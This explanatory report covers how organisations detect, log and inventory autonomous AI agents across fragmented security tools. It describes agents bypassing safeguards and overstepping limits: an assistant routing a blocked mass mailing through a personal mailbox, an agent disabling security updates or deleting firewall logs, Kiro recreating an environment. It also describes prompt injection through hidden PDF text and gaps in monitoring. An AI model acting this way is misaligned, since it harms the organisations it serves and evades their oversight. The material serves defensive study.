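# Detecting and controlling autonomous software agents across fragmented enterprise security tools

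## Software agents and the security tools around them

A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to read mail, query databases, change records and run code, often in several systems within one task. They already own a security stack, a set of products that watch these systems, with separate products for laptops, network traffic, sign-ins and so on. Companies rarely design the stack as a whole, and much of it dates from a time when they had only people and ordinary programs to watch.

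### What an agent is made of

The core of a software agent is a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. An LLM takes in text and returns text, so it cannot alter a bank record on its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, lists what an agent needs besides the LLM: tools, outside data sources, memory, planning workflows, and permissions to act on other systems.

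An agent's parts work in a cycle. The program sends the model a goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program calls the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, describe a continuous loop of planning, acting, reflecting and improving. Some engineers call the software around the model a harness, hence the title of the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026).

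For example, an invoice agent in a company's accounts department might read an email in which a supplier announces a new bank account, look up the supplier's contract in a document store, change the bank details in the finance system and post a note in the team's chat. This task involves four systems, and the agent needs permission in each.

A script could do the same job, and a reviewer could read its code and list every call it will make. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that this is not possible with an agent, because the model picks the action and composes its details while the task is running. If the contract is missing, the invoice agent might search another folder, ask in the chat or write to the supplier. Its tools and permissions limit what it can do, and nothing in the code narrows that down much further. Oswal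 and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which builds controls for agents, and their paper explains a design without measuring how well it works, but this observation does not depend on their product.

They name two more differences. First, an agent may exist only for the length of one task, so any control that requires a person to register the agent beforehand will cause delays or people will skip it. Second, anyone who can call an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, can create an agent.

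Lazer and colleagues set out five levels of independence, from a model that only answers requests (level 0) to one that plans, acts and learns continuously (level 4). Software that uses tools according to preset logic is at level 2. The invoice agent is at about level 3, where a system plans and acts with little oversight.

### Credentials and connections

Each of the four systems has to grant the invoice agent access. Security staff use the term non-human identity for an account, key or certificate that belongs to software rather than a person. Companies already had many of these for backups and scheduled reports before they adopted agents. An agent may have its own non-human identity, share one with other programs or use an employee's login.

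The agent presents an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder call a system within stated limits until the pass expires or someone revokes it. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, which makes them worth stealing. Many are issued through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or organisation grant software limited access without sharing a password. An accounts clerk who connects the invoice agent to a mailbox sees a consent screen listing the access the agent wants, such as reading mail but not sending it. When the clerk agrees, a token with those limits comes from the identity provider, the central service that checks who is signing in and issues proof of it to other systems. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the mail system checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but not why the agent made it.

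While OAuth governs access, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common interface for discovering and calling external tools and data. A finance system that supports MCP publishes a list of operations, each with a name, a plain-language description and the values it needs, and the model uses the descriptions to choose among them. Developers therefore don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and system. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency names MCP among the new standards that government bodies may have to manage when they coordinate agents. The six agencies warn that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a tool's reply can carry instructions back to the model.

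Such smuggled instructions are a form of prompt injection. An LLM receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text and does not reliably distinguish them, so an attacker can put instructions in the material. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompts cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. An attacker targeting the invoice agent would not need a password or a flaw in the mail software. It might be enough to add a line of white text to an attached PDF, instructing the agent to apply the new account number to every contract with that supplier's parent company.

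### Four cases

People use "rogue agent" for several situations that call for different handling.

An approved agent can make mistakes without an attacker being involved. The invoice agent could confuse two suppliers with similar names and overwrite a correct account number. The agencies also describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats its purpose.

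An approved agent can also be hijacked, meaning that someone else takes control of it through prompt injection, a compromised tool or a stolen credential. Its account and permissions are still valid, so the finance system may record the same event after a hijacking as after an honest mistake, that the invoice agent changed a bank account with a valid token. Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer rights manipulates it into using its own.

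An unregistered agent, often called a shadow agent, runs without the security team's knowledge. A salesperson who connects an online assistant to the company mailbox has probably created one, most likely in good faith. Even if the assistant works well, the security team has set no limits on it, and nobody will think to disconnect it when the salesperson leaves. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that identity checks, policy decisions and records of actions all start when an agent presents itself to the control system, which an ungoverned agent does not do.

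Attackers also run their own agents, which the company never approved and which are meant to do harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about them, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, on 1 December 2026. It reports numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, involving attack kits such as ARTEX and HexStrike. CISA assesses that the kits bring no new techniques and exploit the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more targets. It advises defenders to look for high-volume bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. A register of approved agents is little help against an attacker's agent, at least until the intruder steals a credential. An attacker's agent that obtains the invoice agent's token will appear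 in the logs as the invoice agent.

### The six-agency guidance

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Its co-authors are the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document mainly covers agents built on large language models and groups the risks into five categories, each with a scenario.

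Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. In a scenario similar to that of the invoice agent, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract store, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity.

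Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up an agent. In one example, a customer-support agent relies on permission checks that the system ran only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can use those stale approvals to reach account functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies list misread goals, deceptive conduct and manipulation as behaviour risks. For example, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking.

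Structural risks arise in the connections between agents, tools and outside components, where one agent can invent an output that the next treats as fact. Accountability risks arise when something goes wrong and the cause can't be traced. For example, if several agents share the work of approving a payment that turns out to be wrong, investigators with fragmented logs cannot establish which component or design choice caused the error.

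All five scenarios are illustrations. The agencies give no incident counts or test results, so the document describes what can go wrong but can't be used to rank the categories by frequency. One merit of the document is that the agencies have no product to sell.

Its plainest advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. The invoice agent's task is too risky by that standard, because a wrong bank account would send money to the wrong place. A company that took the advice literally would let the agent read the email, find the contract and prepare the change, but have a person make it. The agencies are not wholly consistent, since they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and the additional agreement of several agents for high-stakes ones. Organisations would have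 little use for these controls if they gave agents only harmless work. I read this mostly as a realistic allowance for companies that will give agents riskier work anyway.

In advice published on 24 July 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) again recommended minimal permissions and human approval of "high-impact or sensitive actions".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment), oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). In October, CISA, the NSA and the US standards institute NIST listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, from preparation to reporting, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

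### What the security products watch

The six agencies want organisations to treat agent security as part of ordinary cyber security, though they concede that agent tooling has gaps. In practice, that means starting with the products a company already has.

Endpoint tools run on laptops and servers. They record which programs start, which commands run, which files change and which network connections the machine opens. Network filters, chiefly firewalls and web proxies, sit between those machines and the internet. They allow or block connections and log them. Some proxies also decrypt traffic, inspect it and re-encrypt it. The identity provider records sign-ins and the tokens it issues.

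Cloud and software-as-a-service monitors cover applications that run on someone else's computers, such as the invoice agent's document store and chat. They depend heavily on the records those applications keep, and *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, from ASD's ACSC, warns that each application may have its own log format or no logging at all. Data-loss tools look for sensitive information leaving the organisation. The definition in CISA's *TIC 3.0 Security Capabilities Catalog* (2023) covers both accidental and malicious leaks.

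A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many of these sources and searches them for threats. It is the closest thing most stacks have to a common view, but it can only search the logs it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (ASD's ACSC, 2025) gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts. The SIEM cannot detect activity on the other two.

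### Why stacks accumulate

Companies rarely buy these products together. One interviewee in ITPro's *Tool sprawl* described a typical history in which a company adds one tool to meet a compliance rule, another after a breach and another because a vendor made a good case, until it owns dozens. Tim Grieveson of the security firm ThingsRecon told ITPro that companies also acquire tools through mergers or because individual teams ask for them. If the network and cloud teams have separate budgets, each will also tend to buy tools for its own area.

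Vendors also contribute to tool sprawl. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity tool sprawl is out of control* cites more than 3,700 vendors with more than 8,000 products, most of them aimed at a specific weakness. It also cites nearly 1,300 mergers and acquisitions in the industry between 2021 and 2023. Many small firms build one product and hope to be acquired, which may leave their customers with a product whose future is uncertain.

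Getting rid of a product is harder than buying one. Contracts run for fixed terms, and renewing a product takes less effort than removing it, which might also leave an unforeseen gap. Some products are barely used. ASD's ACSC cautions that expensive platforms for automating incident response may go unused if staff lack the confidence or skill to run them. Organisations also keep duplicates. Cybersecurity Dive found it "not uncommon" for an organisation to have two or three endpoint or similar tools.

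Much of this evidence comes from trade-press interviews, some with people whose employers sell security products. The vendor counts describe the market, not what any one company runs. The problem is older than today's agents. Several studies in *A Multi-Vocal Review of Security Orchestration* (2020) had already found that security staff lacked a platform for easily integrating their tools and getting a complete view of their systems.

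A company can have good reasons to own many security products. The six agencies recommend overlapping layers of control and several independent monitoring systems that check one another, which is hard to achieve with very few suppliers. The harm comes from fragmentation, which means that the products do not share data, identities or policy. A company with ten products that exchange records and recognise the same accounts may be less fragmented than a company with four that do not. Consolidation, which means replacing many products with fewer, usually one vendor's platform, reduces fragmentation only if the parts of the new platform share the data, identities or policy that the old products did not.

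## How an agent's actions get lost between tools

The invoice agent's task runs through four systems, and a company can have a log of every step and still be unable to tell what happened. In one possible set-up, the agent runs on its vendor's servers. An accounts clerk connected it to the company's mail and document store through OAuth, so it uses the clerk's access in both. It signs in to the finance system with an integration account that two older programs also use, and it has a bot account in the chat. Products differ in what they log, but the logs could look like this.

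| Step | Where the record is | Name in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the supplier's email | Mail audit log | The clerk | Whether the clerk or the agent opened the email, and any instructions hidden in it |
| Looks up the contract | Document store audit log | The clerk | Which email prompted the search, and what the agent took from the contract |
| Changes the bank details | Finance system change log | The integration account | Which of three programs made the change, and where the new number came from |
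| Posts a note in chat | Chat audit log | The invoice bot | Which change the note refers to, and whether the note is accurate |

The other products add little. The identity provider recorded the clerk's consent, perhaps months ago, and the tokens it has issued since. The endpoint tool and the network filter recorded nothing, because the agent never used a company laptop or the company network. Buying mail, documents and chat from one supplier doesn't put their activity in one log either. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) treats the logs of Exchange, SharePoint Online and Teams separately.

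The program around the model temporarily keeps a fuller record of the task. Investigators could use it to answer most of the questions in the right-hand column, but in this set-up the seller has the record and may not keep it or hand it over. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies want developers to build comprehensive logging into agents by default, but they warn that the logs are very large and often repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything useful. They add that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again, so investigators can't count on re-running the task to see what it did.

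### Coverage

The endpoint tool and the network filter missed the agent because its actions never passed a point they monitor. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes this gap for agents that run inside Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365. An agent in Salesforce can start from an automated workflow, read customer records and comment on cases without sending anything through a gateway, a checkpoint the customer places in the path of agents' traffic. The article says most agents never touch such a gateway, but it gives no figures for this and appears to come from Reco, a vendor that sells security for these platforms.

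It also describes a case at an unnamed company where an employee asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing, which failed because it exceeded a limit on recipients. The assistant was also connected to the employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the batch from there. The employee agreed without noticing that this bypassed the company's system. According to the article, the number of outside recipients is unknown, as one would expect when the last step happens in a mailbox the company doesn't monitor.

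An action the company can't see may still be recorded by the platform where it happened. Salesforce and Slack keep their own logs, but customers get only the detail each platform offers. The agencies also point out that tools carry out many of an agent's actions and may do so outside the agent's own monitoring. For example, the agent's log might show that it called a currency converter but not that the converter sent a copy of the invoice elsewhere.

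### Attribution

The logs list the clerk as the user for the first two steps, although the clerk may have been away at the time. Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and on whose authority, and it fails here because the agent used the clerk's access.

Token Security, which sells identity products for agents, had this problem with its own agent, Rehearsal. The company describes it in *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (The Hacker News, 2026). Rehearsal is an assistant that opens pages, sets filters and fills in forms within the user's browser. A website recognises a signed-in user by a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. The cookie doesn't indicate whether a person or a program is acting, so the server can't distinguish Rehearsal's clicks from the user's. Token has a commercial interest in the subject, but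 any web developer could confirm that session cookies work this way.

Token solved the problem for Rehearsal because it owns both the agent and the application, so it could make the agent identify itself to the application. An agent working in another company's application has no such arrangement, and the available remedies are partial. Chrome marks the pages its agent visits in the user's history, but Token found no description of how Chrome or Edge would notify the application that an agent is acting. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signed requests, identifies the agent but not the person it works for.

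A log can also attribute actions to the right agent without showing that the agent has been hijacked. In the six agencies' procurement scenario, other agents implicitly trusted the hijacked one, and the legitimate-looking audit logs delayed detection. ASD's ACSC and its partners explain the delay in their discussion of stolen identities. Detection models typically learn what normal behaviour looks like, and an intruder using a trusted identity may appear normal until someone confirms an anomaly.

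### Correlation

Even if all four records exist and carry the right names, an investigator still has to establish that they belong to one task, and nothing in the table is common to all of them. Investigators usually resort to matching records by account and time, which works poorly on a busy day. If the clerk's account opened forty emails in the hour before the bank details changed, any of them could have been the cause.

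Microsoft addresses this problem in its own products by recording session and token identifiers in its sign-in logs and those of Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's services. Analysts can use the identifiers to follow one session across these services. Microsoft acknowledges that threat hunters previously relied on complex joins between tables, "often with limited accuracy". If the invoice agent used the same sign-in for Microsoft mail and a Microsoft document store, the company could link the first two steps. A finance system from another supplier would not carry the identifiers, so the change of bank details, the most important step, would remain unlinked.

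Records can be scattered even within one company's cloud. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro team investigates alarms in the service behind its coding tools. An alarm may have several possible causes, and the evidence for each is in a "different log group, account, and query language". The team now has an agent do the search, and in one case it produced a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. This is a success story from a team that sells the tool, but it suggests that a persistent search can make up for some of the missing links between records.

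The same problem is worse in the agencies' scenario of the wrongly approved payment. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes, each within a limited scope, so no single log records the whole decision. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the company would struggle both to find the fault and to demonstrate compliance. Complete logs from each agent would not be enough without a record of what the agents passed to one another.

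### Meaning

Even a complete and correctly joined record may contain nothing alarming. The invoice agent has permission for all four steps. The harm comes from how the steps are connected, because the new account number came from an email and nobody confirmed it with the supplier. A product that checks each action separately has no basis for flagging any of them.

The Hacker News gives similar examples. A support agent that pulls customer data may be doing its job or stealing the data, and a finance agent that creates an OAuth connection may be doing integration work or starting an attack. In the mass-mailing case, the assistant was connected to the personal mailbox and the employee approved the sending, but together these steps bypassed the recipient limit. The remedy was a rule blocking any attempt to reach more than fifty external domains. Enforcing that rule only requires counting domains,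 whereas a rule for the invoice agent would depend on where the new number came from, which the finance system does not record.

### Time

The invoice agent might finish in under a minute, well before its actions become searchable. According to a Microsoft training page, an audit record takes 30 minutes to 24 hours to appear in search results. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Audit and Logging* gives the same range, with 30 minutes for Exchange and SharePoint. Microsoft later replaced its table of delays with a statement, quoted in michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, that guarantees no specific time but describes 60 to 90 minutes as typical for mail, documents and chat. Some of these figures are a few years old, and they apply to searches of the audit log, so a company may receive some events sooner by another route.

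The delay matters most when damage quickly becomes permanent. If an agent enters the wrong account number for a supplier on Tuesday and the company pays suppliers on Friday, a 90-minute delay still leaves time to correct it. When an agent sends an email or deletes a database, any damage is immediate. Faster logs help only if a person or system acts on them, and the agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

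Records can also expire before anyone needs them. Microsoft 365 keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. A company that discovers a diverted payment at its annual audit may find that the mail record is already gone.

### The odds of a complete record

Small losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose, with figures that come from no source, that each of the four steps leaves a correct record with probability 0.9, and that each of the three links joining one record to the next also works with probability 0.9. If the seven are independent, the probability of a complete record is

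0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

The company could then reconstruct about 48% of tasks from start to finish, even though each part of the system works nine times out of ten. Perfect links would raise the figure only to 0.9⁴, or 66%. Raising all seven probabilities to 0.99 would give 93%. The calculation includes coverage, attribution and correlation but not meaning or time, so even a fully reconstructed task might look harmless or come to light too late.

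Independence is a strong assumption because one setting may control logging for a whole suite of products, in which case the records tend to be kept or lost together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once because they share a component or supplier. At the extreme, all seven parts fail on the same tasks, so the company has a complete record 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%. If the failures were independent, it would lose all seven about once in ten million tasks.

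If failures instead never coincide, each of the seven parts would spoil a different 10% of tasks, for a total of 70%, leaving 30% complete. Parts with a reliability of 0.9 can therefore leave anywhere from 30% to 90% of tasks complete, and a company that tests its products one at a time can't tell where in that range it falls.

The average is even less useful against attackers, who have a reason to cause the failures. The insider in the agencies' patching scenario had the agent delete the firewall logs. A company with complete records of 90% of its ordinary tasks might have no records of the task it most needs to examine.

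### The Amazon outages

The best-known dispute over how much blame an agent deserves concerns Amazon's outages of late 2025 and March 2026. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

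Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event was extremely limited and affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It added that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon also said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

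Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected".

Both Amazon and the newspaper accept that AI tools were involved and that an employee's permissions let the change through. They disagree about which was the cause. A log that recorded only the employee's role would favour Amazon's version, while one that also recorded the agent's choice of action would favour the newspaper's. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, makes sense in either case. Nothing in the reports suggests that Amazon's engineers could not work out what had happened, so the case is evidence of a dispute about responsibility, not of missing logs.

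*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents that hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The Financial Times viewed two versions of a briefing document for an internal meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the reference was wrong or embarrassing.

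Amazon answered that the incidents were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have, and maintained that AI was not the cause.

The parties also dispute what Amazon did next. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but notes that Amazon denied any such requirement. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the additional reviews as fact.

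The wiki incident shows a limit of logging actions. According to Amazon, the tool changed nothing itself. A log of changes would correctly identify the engineer, but the tool's part in the decision would be recorded only if someone had kept the conversation. The same could happen in the accounts department if the invoice agent only prepares a change of bank details and the clerk makes it. The finance system would then record the clerk's action but not the agent's recommendation, unless the company stores them together.

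### Whether agents add new risk

Amazon's defence resembles a broader argument that agents bring no risk of their own and merely inherit the access problems companies already had. Cosgrove (2026) makes this argument in an opinion piece, *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, whose summary is that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* explains the mechanism. A team may spend two weeks deciding what a new agent may do, but if it adds the agent to an existing application, the agent runs under that application's identity. The agent can then reach everything the application's account, keys and OAuth grants allow, regardless of what the team wrote down. Convective is an AI integration consultancy, but any company can check this in its own accounts.

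Many of these problems also occur without AI agents. A scheduled script in a supplier's cloud leaves the same coverage gap as an agent. Programs shared accounts, and fraudsters persuaded accounts clerks to change bank details, long before language models existed. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that face many of the same threats, but conclude that the risks of agents extend beyond those of traditional software and that controls designed for people do not always work on agents.

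Removing surplus access would probably have prevented the December outage, which Amazon itself blames on a role with too many permissions. Disconnecting the personal mailbox would also have prevented the harm in the mass-mailing case. But an ordinary mailing program stops and reports an error when it reaches a limit, whereas the assistant looked for another route and decided to use access that the employee had granted for other purposes.

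Tidier permissions would have done less to prevent the bad advice in March, because the tool only needed to be able to read a wiki to give it, though they might have limited the damage afterwards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, reports that a paper from AWS itself warns that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble.

The invoice agent is the strongest counterexample to the claim that nothing is new. A company could give it its own account, restrict it to one mailbox and remove every permission it doesn't need, but its job would still require it to read emails from outsiders and change bank details. Hidden text in one of those emails might change what the agent does next, whereas a conventional script with the same two permissions would copy a number from a fixed field regardless of what the rest of the message said. Cleaning up old access is therefore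 a sensible place to start, but it doesn't remove this risk.

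## Finding the agents an organisation does not know about

A company can correct an agent's permissions only if it knows the agent exists. Unregistered agents are rarely well hidden. Each needs a credential, somewhere to run and access to a model, and most companies already own a product that records at least one of these. No product records all three for every agent, so security teams have to run several kinds of search and combine the results.

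### Access records, laptops and browsers

The OAuth grants at the identity provider are usually the easiest place to start. Each entry lists the outside application, the user who consented and the access that user allowed. If the security team had never heard of the invoice agent, the grants would show that an accounts clerk had let an outside application read mail and documents. The team would still have to work out that the application was an agent, because a calendar plug-in produces the same kind of entry.

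Many agents access applications without a grant. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a vendor-contributed article, describes personal assistants that sign in with a password saved in their own browser, which looks to the application like the employee logging in. Others use an API key or personal access token that the employee created.

The identity provider also has no record of applications that people sign in to separately. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), which comes from the vendor Reco, reports that about 1,280 third-party products in the environments studied had AI built in. Only about 282 of them were behind single sign-on, which lets people use one sign-in at the identity provider for many applications. A product with AI features is not necessarily an agent, so the other thousand or so are only places to look for agents.

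An endpoint tool can list the programs running on a laptop and search for agents' configuration files. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), company laptops now run coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, desktop agents, code editors with built-in AI, local models and home-made scripts, often outside any inventory. Configuration files are useful because they remain when the agent is not running and often list the MCP servers it connects to. This search misses agents on an employee's own computer or a vendor's servers, including the invoice agent. It can also miss a home-made script because the script may have any name.

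A security team might try to avoid the naming problem by looking for behaviour, such as a program that contacts a model and then runs commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* distinguishes what a program does from what it is, and argues that behaviour alone is not enough because of "behavioural twins", different programs that act alike. For example, a developer's build script and a coding agent might both open a terminal, edit forty files and contact an outside server. To tell them apart, the team needs something that identifies the program, such as the publisher's signature or a known configuration file.

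Browser extensions need a separate search because they run inside the browser and do not appear as separate programs. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can list the installed extensions and their permissions. An extension that can read and change every page can access any web application the user has open. The list leaves out extensions in browsers the company does not manage, and agents built into a browser. The Hacker News gives the example of Atlassian's Dia, which reads open pages and connects to Slack and Gmail. An endpoint tool would find Dia as an installed program, but the extension list might be empty.

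### Networks, platforms and code

A security team can search its network filter logs for the known addresses of the large model providers. A laptop that contacts one of them hundreds of times overnight is probably running an automated program rather than a chat window. This method can find home-made scripts that the file search missed, but not models that run locally or agents that run on a vendor's servers. Unless the filter decrypts the traffic, the logs show its destination and volume but not the content of the requests.

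Agents that never touch the company network are easier to find through the administrative interfaces of business software. Reco's article distinguishes agents that a company builds on its own infrastructure from those it configures on someone else's platform and those it inherits when a supplier adds them to an existing product. A platform's console typically lists the configured agents and who created them. Inherited agents are harder to notice because nobody adopts them. In August 2026, for instance, Salesforce launched Slack Code, which lets users tag a coding agent into a Slack conversation to write code and propose the change. Administrators therefore have to check each platform's release notes and settings as well as its list of agents.

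Cloud accounts hold many of the agents that developers build. The cloud provider's inventory shows programs, service accounts and the use of hosted models. The bill can be just as informative, since a charge for model use in an account with no approved AI project is worth investigating. The inventory will not include an account that a team opened with its own credit card.

A search of code repositories can find an agent before anyone runs it. The search looks for agent-building frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, calls to model providers, and stray API keys. The repository usually identifies the author. The search also returns abandoned experiments, but a bigger problem is that it misses the many agents that have no repository. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes on non-human identities, cites a count by Zenity, an agent security vendor, in which people who are not professional developers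 had built 82% of the agents.

Agents connect through MCP servers, so finding an unfamiliar server often leads to an agent the organisation did not know about. *Exposed by Design* (2026) explains that these servers are hard to find because they have no entry of their own in the internet's naming system and no predictable port, the number by which a scanner normally recognises a service. The paper combined eleven sources, including certificate logs, software registries, MCP directories and internet scan databases, to confirm 640 live servers in July 2026. It warns that curated samples and repository data give biased estimates of how many are exposed. Its method covers only servers reachable from the internet. A company can scan its own network for others, but some MCP servers run on the same laptop as the agent and open no port, so only the configuration file reveals them.

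### From findings to a registry

After these searches, the invoice agent might be on three lists, as an outside application with access to the clerk's mail, as an integration account in the finance system and as a bot in the chat. An analyst has to recognise that the three entries are the same agent. The names may not match, but all three might connect from the same vendor's servers, or the same clerk might have set them up in the same week. The analyst also has to notice that two older programs share the integration account, or the registry will attribute their work to the agent.

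The merged entry should then answer the basic questions listed in *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body: where the agent runs, what it can reach, which credentials it holds, who approved it and who owns it now. Ownership is often the hardest to establish. The person who clicked "allow", the creator listed in a platform's console and the last person to change the code are all reasonable first guesses, but any of them may have changed jobs. If nobody claims the agent, administrators sometimes disable its access and wait for a complaint, which is risky if the agent handles supplier payments.

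Few companies seem to have finished this work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports on a survey of 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Only 15% said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In another survey, conducted in September and October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) asked 285 IT and security professionals about agent registries. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, sponsored the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire. Only 21% had a registry that updates in real time, while 32% had one that does not and another 32% planned to build one within a year. Asked where registries are kept, 60% named a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider, 34% an internal service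 registry and 17% an outside agent platform. These shares total 153%, so many respondents must have named more than one place.

Registries kept in several places disagree partly because they count different things. An identity provider counts accounts and applications, an agent platform counts agents, and a service registry counts running programs. Twenty agents that share one service account are one entry in the identity provider and may be twenty on the agent platform. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) found that 43% of respondents had agents that use shared accounts. Conversely, the invoice agent is one entry on its vendor's platform but leaves traces under three names elsewhere. Giving each agent its own identity would remove much of this confusion.

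Timing causes further disagreement. A registry that updates each night will miss an agent that existed for ten minutes in the afternoon. Someone may delete an agent from its platform but leave its OAuth grant in place, so one registry shows it as gone and another as active. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) suggests this happens often, since only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

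The registry also has to keep up with new agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* uses a simple compounding model to argue that agents speed up the growth of unapproved software because they produce more of it. For example, if each unlisted agent leads to 1.1 further unlisted agents or scripts before someone deals with it, the total keeps growing, whereas at 0.9 it shrinks. Faster discovery lowers that number, but the paper does not treat detection as sufficient, since someone also has to register or remove what the search finds.

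### Estimating how many remain

Two overlapping lists can give a rough idea of how many agents neither of them contains. Statisticians call the technique capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count wild animals. If the first method finds n₁ agents, the second finds n₂ and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a search of OAuth grants finds 120 agents and a search of network traffic finds 100, with 60 in common. The network search found half of the agents on the OAuth list. If it also found half of all agents, then its 100 agents are half the total, which is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. The two lists together contain 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different agents, so neither search found the other 40.

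This estimate, known as Lincoln-Petersen, depends on strong assumptions. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) gives the main two: the lists are independent, and every member of the population has the same chance of being on a given list. The second is unlikely to hold for agents. A popular assistant with an ordinary OAuth grant and heavy traffic is easy for both methods to detect, while a script that runs once a month with an API key is hard for both. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) explains that members with a small chance of capture are underrepresented on the lists as a result.

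The error can be large. In the invented company below, the two methods work independently within each group, and the totals are the same as before.

| Agents | Actual number | Found by OAuth search | Found by network search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Hard to find | 300 | 40 | 30 | 4 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 100 | 60 |

The formula still gives 200 agents, which implies that 40 were missed, but the company has 400 and has missed 240. Most of the overlap comes from agents that are easy to find, which makes both methods look more thorough than they are.

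If the security team can tell the groups apart, it can estimate the size of each one separately. The easy group gives 80 × 70 / 56 = 100 and the hard group gives 40 × 30 / 4 = 300, which are both correct. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) describes this method but cautions that some dependence between the lists may remain. The estimate for the hard group is also fragile because only four agents appear in both lists. It would have been 600 with an overlap of two, and 200 with an overlap of six.

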